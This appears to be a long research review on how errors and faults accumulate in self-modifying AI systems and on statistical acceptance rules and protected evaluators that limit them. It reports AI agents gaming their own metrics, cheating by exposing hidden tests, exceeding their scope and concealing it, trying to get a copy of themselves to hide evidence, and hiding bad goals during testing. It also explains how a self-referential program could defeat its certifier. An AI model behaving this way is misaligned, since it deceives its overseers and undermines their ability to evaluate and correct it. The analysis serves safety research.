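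Difficulty alone cannot explain the drop, because the milestones are the same in both settings. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate but broke existing ones faster than they fixed them. The researchers tracked each test that began to fail until it passed again or the sequence ended. In the later milestones, most failures were carried over from earlier milestones or came from tests that could no longer run.

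One early mistake can fail tests at many later milestones and may be counted each time, so the drop from 80% to 38% does not mean that the share of sound changes fell by half. The benchmark also had no checker to reject a bad milestone, so the sequence continued whether or not the agents' work was correct. Agents could run tests themselves, and those that tested in moderation did better than those that kept editing the same files with little testing. The result shows how faults accumulate when d is low and nothing filters the changes. An acceptance rule might do considerably better.

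Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents write programs from scratch and extend them across 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for other languages, automatic fixes, and matching by code structure. The agent never sees the tests, and it starts each new checkpoint with its earlier code but no memory of writing it.

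None of the 15 models got through a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, but passed both the new tests and all those from earlier checkpoints at only 14.8%. So at almost half of the checkpoints where it passed the new tests, it failed at least one earlier test. Unlike *SWE-Milestone*, this benchmark has no comparison where agents start each checkpoint from correct code, so its results can't separate the effect of inherited faults from that of later checkpoints being harder.

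Orlanski and colleagues also measured how hard the code was becoming to change. They tracked "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. It rose in 77% of runs. Human-written projects deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts. Instructions to write clean code improved the agents' initial code but did not slow its decline. Tangled code could plausibly raise g above zero, because it makes the next change harder to get right even if it contains no fault yet.

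In both benchmarks, the model and its scaffolding stayed the same throughout. The agents damaged the code they were editing but not their own ability to edit it, so these results may understate how much error would accumulate in a system that edits itself.

### Does the risk per step stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a formula like the one for total error fits METR's data on AI agents fairly well. METR records how often an agent completes tasks that take people different lengths of time. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time that a person would need. Its success rate then falls like the activity of a radioactive substance:

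P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Here T₅₀ is the length of task that the agent completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 59 minutes. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so the model would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. For a 99% success rate, tasks could be only about 1/70 of T₅₀, or 51 seconds. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that the agents of the time were not good at recovering from mistakes.

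In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A more flexible curve had fitted the data with a risk that falls as the task proceeds:

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)ᵏ)

A k of 1 gives the half-life formula, and a k below 1 means the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, an agent would complete 6% of tasks that are ten times as long as T₅₀, compared with 0.1% under the half-life formula. But it would do worse on short tasks than the half-life formula predicts, and would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks about 1/1,200 as long as T₅₀ or shorter. Another curve that fits equally well gives a very different figure, so Ord calls estimates at this level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

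A falling risk would support the commenter who expected later modifications to be safer, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these curves cannot reveal whether the risk falls during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a high constant risk per minute and half have a low one. Agents soon fail most of the high-risk tasks, so the long tasks they complete are mainly low-risk ones, and the overall curve looks as if the risk had fallen. Ord raised this possibility in 2025. The same effect applies to self-modifying systems. If many systems start with different error rates, those that survive a thousand changes will tend to be the ones with low rates, even if no system becomes safer.

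Zhao looked for better evidence in repeated attempts at the same task. If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. If the risk falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours, and if the risk rises, it is shorter. In METR's data, no model's results clearly suggested a falling risk. In one release of the data, the results for all five leading models suggested a rising risk, but in a later release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, which these data cannot confirm.

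### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive long sequence so far, on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had gone wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

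Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and told it only the general strategy, the last move and the present position of the disks. Several copies proposed each move, and the system drew more proposals until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If each copy is right with probability p and all the wrong copies agree on the same mistake, then:

P(wrong move wins) = 1 / [1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ]

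If each copy errs about once in 1,000 moves, the chance of completing the puzzle without voting is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move, which leaves about a 65% chance of at least one error over the whole puzzle. A lead of three reduces the rate to about one in a billion and the overall chance to about 0.1%. With a lead of three, the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a small lead is enough to make even very long sequences reliable.

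Voting among copies of a model depends on the copies making different mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs never failed on the same move. In the full puzzle, shared mistakes were more common than chance would predict. Discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted reduced shared mistakes, since these answers often came from faulty reasoning. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

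Voting on self-modifications would be much harder than voting on moves in the puzzle, where each move has a single right answer that follows from a strategy the researchers supplied. Two copies of a model asked to improve a coding agent will write different programs, and both may be sound. The copies could instead vote on whether to accept a given change. If a checker misses 17.1% of faulty changes, as on the hard pairs of patches, and its errors vary randomly between attempts, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the miss rate to 0.9%. But in the earlier example with the same average, the checker always caught four faults in five and missed each of the others 85.5% of the time. Voting would raise that checker's miss rate to 19.9%, because the wrong verdict would win almost every vote on the hard faults.

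The puzzle also involves no self-modification, since the model stays the same from the first move to the last. A wrong move would change the position of the disks but not how well the next copy of the model votes.

### Experiments that change the agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine is one of the few experiments in which an agent edits the code that will produce its next edit. The experiment measured the agent's scores but not how many accepted changes were faulty.

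In *ScienceClaw* (2026), agents in 23 scientific disciplines update their own programs over seven rounds, while one agent stays frozen at its starting version as a control. After each round, the researchers save a copy of every agent and test it on problems not used in the updates. Comparing the results with the frozen agent's can show whether the updates are making an agent better or worse over time. But GPT-5.4 writes the updates, Qwen3.5-27B runs the agents, and neither model changes. A bad update can therefore harm an agent's scientific work without making the model that writes the next update less capable.

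To estimate g and d, researchers would need a longer sequence of updates, including changes to the part of the system that writes and checks updates. They would need to insert known faults at the start, then count how many the system removes and how many new ones it adds, compared with a copy that began without the inserted faults.

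## Can an acceptance rule limit the total error?

A self-modifying system can keep its total chance of error from approaching certainty by demanding stronger evidence for each successive change. Researchers proposed several such rules in 2025 and 2026. The strictest rule limits the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement, however many changes the system tries. These rules define an improvement as a higher average score on a chosen set of tasks, so a change that passes can still contain a fault.

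### Why keeping every higher score goes wrong

The usual rule is to test each change on a small set of problems and keep it if the score goes up. Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one, but the two get different results on 10 of 40 problems. There is a 38% chance that the new version will score higher on those ten by luck alone. A system that tried 100 such changes would keep about 38 of them.

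Picking the best of several candidates increases the effect of luck. If a system tests 20 of these worthless changes, the best will appear, on average, about 14 percentage points better than the current version. Reusing the same 40 problems in every round adds more error, because each new change builds on versions that the system chose for doing well on those problems. If the scoring involves no randomness, the recorded score can only rise under this rule, even if the system's real ability is falling.

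In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) compares this to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and keeping whichever look significant. A larger set of problems only delays false positives, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems while the number of comparisons keeps growing.

ZayxShawn tested the usual acceptance rule on small language models that changed only their own prompts. In one experiment, the prompt started with a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. The rule judged changes on 40 arithmetic problems and also accepted many other changes. On a separate set of 120 problems, 30% to 42% of all the changes it accepted brought no improvement. When no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly, the rule accepted 13 to 21 spurious changes per run, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 points.

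PACE replaces this rule with a betting game. Both versions attempt the same problems, and the system ignores any problem on which they get the same result. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of it on the new version for each remaining problem. The wealth grows by half if the new version is right and the old one wrong, and halves if the reverse is true. The system accepts the change if the wealth reaches 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses.

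If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever multiplying the wealth by 20 is at most one in 20. This bound, Ville's inequality, holds however often the system checks the wealth, so the system can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the experiment with the harmful instruction, PACE removed the instruction in every run and accepted no other change.

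The 5% limit applies to each change separately. If a system tests 100 worthless changes and their errors are independent, it could accept about five, with a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one. PACE therefore slows the growth of total error but does not stop it.

### An error budget for the whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues proposed in October 2025 and have since revised, limits the error over a whole run. The designers first choose an error budget δ, such as 5%. Each change then goes through five steps:

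1. The system proposes changes and may compare them on development data, which it can reuse freely.
2. It selects one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring rule and the method of drawing test examples.
3. It reserves part of the budget, αₖ for the kth test, before it sees any results.
4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn examples and compares their scores on each one.
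5. It adopts the candidate if the evidence is strong enough for αₖ, and otherwise keeps the current version. It never gets the reserved part of the budget back.

The test can be a betting game like PACE's, with acceptance at a wealth of 1/αₖ. One suitable way to divide the budget is:

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

The guarantee is that the chance of ever accepting a non-improving change is at most δ. The proof is short:

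1. Whatever happened earlier, if the kth candidate is no better than the current version, its test accepts it with probability at most αₖ.
2. The probability that the kth candidate is no better and still passes is therefore at most αₖ.
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So the chance of any such error in the whole run is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …
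4. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel and the sum is δ.

The third step does not require the errors to be independent. This matters because each candidate descends from changes that the system accepted earlier.

The risk allowed for the kth change is roughly proportional to 1/k², which falls fast enough to keep the total risk bounded. The system tests each change more strictly than the one before, so it does not have to infer this decrease from its own record. Later changes add almost nothing to the total risk, which, for average scores, is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from proof.

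### How the rule performed

Wu and colleagues tried the rule on a program that estimates integrals (areas under curves) by dividing them into intervals. Each change altered the number of intervals, and the score was the share of 36 integrals that the program estimated accurately enough. The researchers had calculated every result in advance, so they knew which changes were real improvements. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each.

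When the system relied on a quick screening test with eight examples, it accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs, and in every one of those runs it accepted a change that made the program worse. With the Statistical Gödel Machine and a 5% budget, it accepted no non-improving changes in any run. The average final score rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this required 8.9 times as many evaluations.

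This result supports using a second, larger test more than it supports an error budget. A plain 5% test of each change, with no error limit for the whole run, also made no errors and used slightly fewer resources. When the researchers required greater accuracy from the program, even screening alone made no errors.

In a second simulation with invented gains and losses, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3.4–4.0% to 0.15–0.20%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and the final score was lower in all four settings because the system rejected more real improvements. In one setting, it accepted 0.3 real improvements per run instead of 1.3. The error rate alone is a poor measure of an acceptance rule, because a rule that rejected everything would have a total error of zero.

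The only test on a real learning system covered two decisions. The researchers trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They then trained three copies further at different learning rates and compared the best copy with the original on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. The copy was right and the original wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse was true on 954. The system adopted the copy.

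In the second round, the best candidate gained 0.4 points on the development images, but on the 25,000 draws it won 401 times and lost 405 times, so the system rejected it. On another set of images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected candidate was almost exactly as accurate as its parent.

Both decisions look right, but a plain 5% test would have led to the same ones, and two decisions are too few to show whether a 5% limit holds across a long run. The revised paper also no longer counts some earlier results as certified improvements, because the statistical bounds in its graphs do not support them.

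### What a shrinking budget costs

For a simple version of the test, Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many paired evaluations are enough. If the true gain is μ, the test has error limit αₖ, and the system should miss a real improvement with probability at most β, then n must exceed:

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

The table applies this formula with a budget of 5% and a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement.

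| Test number | Allowed chance of error | Evaluations for a gain of 5 points | Evaluations for a gain of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 9,500 | 236,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 14,700 | 368,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20 million | 25,200 | 631,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 20 trillion | 39,800 | 994,000 |

Between the first test and the thousandth, the allowed error falls about 500,000-fold, but the number of evaluations needed rises only about 2.7-fold. The size of the gain matters much more, because confirming a gain one fifth as large takes 25 times as many evaluations. A system that has already made its easy improvements will mostly find small gains.

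If each evaluation is a programming task that takes an agent ten minutes, the first test for a 5-point gain would take one agent 131 days, or 100 agents a little over a day. The thousandth test would take 100 agents three and a half days. More efficient tests exist, so these times could be reduced.

A system that never enlarges its tests will eventually stop improving. Wu and colleagues prove that if every test has the same maximum number of win-or-lose observations, and the error limits have a finite sum, the system will accept only a finite number of changes. In their simulation, each test could use at most 512 observations. By the tenth test, a change with a gain of 0.10 had at most a 14.6% chance of passing under any valid method, and a 4.6% chance under the method they used.

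### Limiting the share of bad changes

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, consider it too restrictive to guard against even a single false acceptance. Their rule, TRUST, limits the proportion of bad changes among those the system accepts. They call the expected value of this proportion the false evolution rate:

false evolution rate = E[ accepted changes that lose at least ε / all accepted changes ]

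Here ε is a loss that the designers are willing to tolerate, and the proportion counts as zero if the system accepts nothing.

TRUST also has a budget, q, but a test with a given error limit uses less of it as the system accepts more changes. If the system has accepted R changes so far, a test with error limit α counts as α/(R + 1) against the budget. After nine acceptances, a test can therefore have an error limit ten times as high as before the first acceptance and use the same amount of the budget.

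This rule keeps the false evolution rate at or below q. If R changes have already been accepted, accepting a bad one adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final proportion of accepted changes that are bad, because the final number of accepted changes will be at least R + 1. The test accepts a bad change with probability at most α, so the expected addition is at most α/(R + 1). The rule counts exactly this amount against q for each test, and the amounts never add up to more than q.

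A language model sets each candidate's share of the remaining budget before the test begins. Its mistakes can therefore waste the budget but cannot invalidate the guarantee.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that changed their own reasoning steps, memory, workflow and choice of tools or methods, while the underlying model stayed fixed. They used two models and three benchmarks covering question answering, reading comprehension and programming. They ran each of the six combinations five times for 30 rounds, using 200 examples for validation and 300 others to measure the results. On average, 45.59% of the changes that the usual rule accepted brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% of those accepted with TRUST.

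That result is much better than the guarantee, which allowed up to 30% of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more. TRUST's average final gain was 24.8 points, compared with 23.6 for the usual rule and 22.4 for PACE. PACE accepted a smaller share of non-improving changes, about 1.1%, but missed more real improvements. Even TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the improvements that its agents proposed.

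Gao and colleagues also tried two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine. One accepted nothing, and the other accepted three changes in all 30 runs. The sample-size formula helps explain why. With 200 examples, a change has a 90% chance of passing the first test only if its gain is at least about 34 points.

### Reusing the validation data

With 200 examples for 30 rounds, a system can hardly avoid reusing them. TRUST corrects for this by demanding more from a candidate whenever a test may draw an example that the system has used before. The strength of the correction is a number, β, which Gao and colleagues set to 0.01. (It is unrelated to the β in the cost formula.)

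The guarantee then depends on an assumption about how much reusing examples can make a bad change look better than it is. With Gao and colleagues' settings, a change that really loses 10 points or more must still appear to lose at least 8 points, on average, on the reused examples. The method does not verify this, and they give no way to find the right β from data.

On one benchmark, 23.3% of the changes accepted by the rule without the correction brought no improvement, compared with 10% when β was 0.01 and none when β was 0.03. But a larger β also made the rule reject more good changes. If an agent sees which examples it failed and writes special instructions for them, its score could easily be inflated by more than 2 points.

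The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids this assumption by requiring fresh examples or by making a narrower claim. In the ImageNet-100 experiment, each test used new random samples from the same pool, which is a valid way to measure accuracy on that pool. But if a system gradually learns the pool, its accuracy there can rise without any improvement on other images. PACE's limit applies to each candidate's test separately, and ZayxShawn leaves the effect of reusing examples across rounds to be measured by experiment.

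The three rules therefore promise different things:

| Rule | What it limits | Limit in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | Chance of accepting one particular change that brings no improvement | 5% for each change |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement | 5% for the whole run |
| TRUST | Expected share of accepted changes that lose at least a set amount | 30%, for losses of 10 points or more |

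If "faulty" means "not an improvement on average", the Statistical Gödel Machine limits total error. TRUST limits something closer to the residual error rate. If a run accepts 20 changes, the Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee gives at least a 95% chance that all 20 are improvements. TRUST's guarantee would allow an average of six of them to lose 10 points or more. It would also allow 30% of runs to accept only bad changes, as long as the other runs accepted no bad ones.

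For a change to an agent's goals, only the first kind of guarantee resembles what Yudkowsky wanted. It may be reasonable to accept a few bad changes to ordinary tools in exchange for faster progress, since the system can repair those tools later.

### Slow decline through tolerated losses

Small losses that an acceptance rule tolerates can add up. A change that loses 3 points does not count as bad under TRUST's guarantee, so ten such changes could take a system from 90% to 60% with a false evolution rate of zero. This did not happen in the experiments, where the largest average drop from an earlier peak was 0.27 points, but they ran for only 30 rounds.

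Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem in 2021 for medical software whose prediction models change after approval. Wu and colleagues report that the three called it bio-creep. A regulator might approve each new model if it is worse than the last by no more than a small margin. If the margin is 2 points and each model is 1 point less accurate than the last, accuracy falls by 20 points after 20 approvals, even though every model met the standard.

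Also comparing each new model with a fixed earlier one would prevent this. If every version must score within 2 points of the original, the total loss can't exceed 2 points. Feng, Emerson and Simon also studied rules that limit the chance of ever approving a bad model. They found that these rules become less able to approve good models as their budget runs down. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this work as a main forerunner of their own.

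*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system called SEA, whose acceptance rule builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine but allows a set amount of loss. The rule requires a larger gain when a change shifts the distribution of scores, because a modified agent may create different situations for itself. Each statistical component is well established, but Sengupta does not claim to have proved the combination safe. SEA solved 34 of 52 SWE-bench tasks with its best model, compared with 29 for a control version. Sengupta left the acceptance rule out of those runs because it was too slow, so the results don't measure its effect.

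### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

An average can rise even when a change breaks things that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, therefore measure two effects separately. (An earlier version of the paper was about "safe harness self-evolution", a harness being what other researchers call scaffolding.) Let Z be the current version's failure rate, L the part of the overall gain that comes from tasks it fails, and D the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks it already handles. Then:

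overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

For example, suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks. If a change adds 6 points to the overall score through those tasks and shifts scores on the others by an average of 5 points, up or down, the overall gain is at least 6 − 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. The acceptance rule uses cautious estimates of these quantities and requires the result to be above zero.

Cai and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a whole run. If the error limits for all the steps add up to at most 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the final version beats the first by at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each step. Like the proof for the Statistical Gödel Machine, this one does not require the steps to be independent.

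The rule treats any change on tasks that already work as a possible loss, so it blocks further improvement once an agent is nearly perfect. A second rule, which measures the actual losses, can allow more improvement. But under any rule, smaller gains take more evaluations to confirm. In the worst case, the number of evaluations grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the remaining gap between the agent's average score and a perfect one.

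A cautious acceptance rule can reject many good changes. In an experiment on data-science programming tasks, agents proposed 288 modifications. Later tests suggested that about a third met the researchers' target for improvement without too much disruption, but the rule, using 48 validation tasks at a time, had accepted only two. Further tests of one rejected change showed, with 95% confidence, that it raised the success rate on the later tasks by at least 5.6 percentage points.

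### Improvements that contain faults

None of these guarantees rules out faults in an accepted change. In the ImageNet-100 experiment, the version that passed so clearly still misclassified 954 of 25,000 draws (3.8%) that its parent had classified correctly. A rule based on average performance might well also have accepted the port of Bun to Rust, despite its regressions.

A rare and severe fault is the more serious case. If a change helps a coding agent solve 5% more tasks but makes it delete a user's files once in 100,000 tasks, the average score goes up and the change should pass under all of these rules. Finding the fault would take far more tests than measuring the gain. Designers could give such a disaster a huge penalty in the score, but the penalty would have no effect unless the disaster occurred during testing. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not limit catastrophic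 losses.

The guarantees also apply only to the tasks the designers specified. If users start giving an improved agent harder work, the certificate for the old mixture of tasks no longer applies. Cai and colleagues can subtract an allowance for such a shift, but only if someone can put an upper limit on the shift in advance.

### An evaluator that never changes

All the guarantees assume that the evaluator works correctly. Wu and colleagues require a "protected verification layer", which contains the evaluator, the test data, the code for the statistical test and the record of the remaining budget. No candidate change may rewrite or bypass any of it.

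Small failures here can invalidate the guarantee. If each restart resets the test counter to 1, it allows another 5% of error, so ten restarts raise the limit on total error from 5% to 55%. A bug like the one in SWE-bench's log reader would make the rule certify improvements in a partly wrong score, and more evidence would not correct it.

Some working systems follow this separation. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that modifies its own harness but cannot change any of the safeguards. These include isolated environments for running code, a check that accepts edits only to the harness, and a scan for attempts to get answers without doing the task. The paper recommends that people also review the modified code before using it.

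A fixed evaluator keeps its own mistakes, which gives other designers a reason to let it change. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that may edit its local evaluator when the evaluator's results differ from real-world results. These edits follow different rules from ordinary edits. Under the Statistical Gödel Machine, such an edit would need its own justification, because a certificate issued by the old evaluator does not authorise a new evaluator.

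## What if a change affects the checker or the system's goals?

A mistake in the checker or the system's goals affects how the system judges every later change. If a bad change only makes the system worse at writing code, an intact checker can still reject the faulty code that results. But a fault in the checker or the goals can make later faults look like successes.

In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, the checker accepted 760 of the 800 sound changes and 20 of the 200 faulty ones. It accepted 78% of proposals, with a residual error rate of 2.6%. Suppose that a bad change doubles the number of faulty proposals to 400 in 1,000. The same checker then accepts only 61% of proposals, and the drop is a sign that something has gone wrong. Suppose instead that the bad change makes the checker accept half of the faulty proposals. The acceptance rate in the system's records then rises to 86%,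 which looks like an improvement in its code, but the residual error rate has risen to 11.6%.

A coding agent's goals lie partly in its prompts and partly in its model's weights. Suppose an agent's prompt tells it to ask before deleting a user's files, and the agent removes this instruction because waiting for answers slows it down. It then finishes more tasks and scores higher, so later versions have no reason to restore the instruction. The checker could catch the change only if someone had written a test for whether the agent asks. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify the problem from one generation to the next.

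### Can tests reveal a system's goals?

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) explains why passing tests may be weak evidence of good goals. The term in the title, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, refers to reasoning about a successor more intelligent than the reasoner.

Some researchers argue that tests are reliable only while the system cannot deceive its testers. A system whose goals conflict with its developers' goals may behave well before it notices the conflict, because it sees no reason not to. Once it notices, it has a reason to keep behaving well until the tests are over, so it passes in both cases. A self-modification that makes the system more intelligent could therefore make it deceptive without changing its goals or its test results.

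Tests can also mislead without deception, because test conditions may differ from real ones. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a program that was supposed to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Such a circuit could pass every test in that laboratory and fail in a room without computers. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even extensive testing is insufficient without a formal understanding of why the system should behave well in use.

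The argument implies a limit on what testing can show statistically. Suppose a change has a 9% chance of containing an ordinary fault that causes a failure once in 100 uses, and a 1% chance of giving the system bad goals that it hides in every test. A thousand clean tests would practically rule out the ordinary fault. With that possibility gone, the probability of bad goals would rise slightly, to 1.1%, and it would stay there even after a million clean tests, because a system that hides bad goals passes as reliably as a sound one.

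### How the argument could fail

The argument is much weaker if the system cannot reliably tell tests from real use. Suppose a system with bad goals recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves in half of the rest. It would misbehave in one test in 200, so its chance of passing 1,000 independent tests would be only 0.7%. If it recognised 99.99% of tests, the chance would be 95%. Deception therefore has to be almost perfect to go undetected through a long series of varied tests, provided that the testers recognise misbehaviour when it occurs.

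Models already recognise some tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.7 correctly concluded that it was being tested and decided not to misbehave. It did not seem to realise that people would read its reasoning. This suggests that the argument could also fail if testers can read a system's reasoning or interpret its internal activity, since they may then detect deception even when its behaviour looks good.

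This would require tools that work reliably on the system in question. According to *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers can reduce deliberate underperformance on ability tests by training the model further on correct answers. It is unclear whether a similar method exists for alignment tests.

Perhaps training rarely produces systems that hide lasting goals of their own. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reviews the evidence that AI systems scheme against their developers and finds that many of the research practices are not rigorous enough. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its permitted scope and tried to conceal what it was doing. A list of known incidents cannot show how often such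 incidents happen, and an agent that conceals one action may not have a lasting hidden goal.

Researchers also disagree about what such incidents mean. In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, finds it worrying that agents from several developers took useful but unauthorised routes. Another expert in the article objects that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incidents possible.

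The argument is also weaker for a change that leaves the system's abilities almost the same. Experience with the old version in real use is then still relevant, and the new version is unlikely to detect a conflict that the old one missed.

### Two cases of inflated scores

An AI system can cheat on a test without having a long-term plan to deceive anyone. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce false reports by its own agents. The system raised its score by getting around the measure of false reports, without solving the underlying problem. A checker that relied only on the score would have accepted this as an improvement. The archive records each modification, so people who review it can investigate why a score rose.

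A case from June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the treatment of cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that it completes half the time (T₅₀ in Ord's formula). METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffolding. Some attempts, for example, exposed information about a task's hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

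| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and more attempts at the same tasks would not show which way of treating the cheating attempts is right. A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. All three estimates also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected.

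METR had to use other evidence to judge what the model could do. The long-term trend and OpenAI's benchmark results suggested that its abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. An acceptance rule based only on scores would lack this safeguard. If a new version cheats more successfully than the old one, a statistical test can show with high confidence that it scores higher, and the system will adopt it.

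When METR considered what the cheating implied about the model's goals, it found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

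A falling rate of recorded misbehaviour could therefore mean either better goals or better concealment. METR thinks that nobody can distinguish these by testing a model in the usual way before release, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

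### A fault that the source code does not contain

Reading the changed code might seem to avoid the problems of testing. In a lecture published in 1984, Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed why this is not enough. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, considered a compiler written in the language that it compiles. Programmers use the existing compiler to turn the source code of the next version into a working program. His example works as follows:

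1. Someone changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret way in.
2. They make a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it adds both changes to the result.
3. They compile this altered compiler once and install it.
4. They remove both changes from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program now looks normal. But the installed compiler still adds the backdoor to each new login program and copies both changes into each new compiler. A reviewer could read every line of source code, or even prove it correct, without finding the fault.

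David A. Wheeler later described a countermeasure in his PhD dissertation. A tester compiles the compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with, and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the final program should be identical to the one the original compiler produces from its own source code. A difference is a sign of tampering or some other fault. The method works as long as the second compiler does not contain the same hidden change.

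Training poses a similar problem for a self-modifying AI, because a model's behaviour depends on weights that do not appear in the training code. If a model grades its successor's answers during training and tends to reward overconfidence, the successor may become overconfident and grade the next model in the same way. This can happen without anyone planting the fault, even if the training code is correct. Wheeler's exact comparison would rarely help, since two different graders would normally produce models with different weights even if both were sound. The headline of Thompson's lecture suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. But in a self-modifying system, earlier versions wrote the software, and the checker is supposed to establish whether those versions are reliable.

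### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

One remedy is to put the evaluator where the system cannot change it, as in the protected layer that Wu and colleagues require. Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. This protection has to cover everything the evaluator depends on, including its compiler, its libraries and any records the system produces. Otherwise the system can change the evidence without changing the evaluator.

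Keeping the certifier secret also helps, because a program that can run the certifier on itself can act to make the verdict wrong. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no program can correctly certify improvements in every possible case. The proof uses programs whose behaviour depends on their own code. For example, a modified program could run the certifier on itself, then perform badly if approved and well if rejected, so that either verdict is wrong.

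As with Rice's theorem, an evaluator can still avoid a false acceptance by rejecting the program. The trick also works only if the program can predict the verdict. A system has less opportunity to predict it when the tests are hidden and the evaluator chooses some of them at random.

The main objection to a fixed evaluator is that it becomes outdated as the system improves. Its tasks may become too easy to distinguish a better version from a worse one. For example, METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

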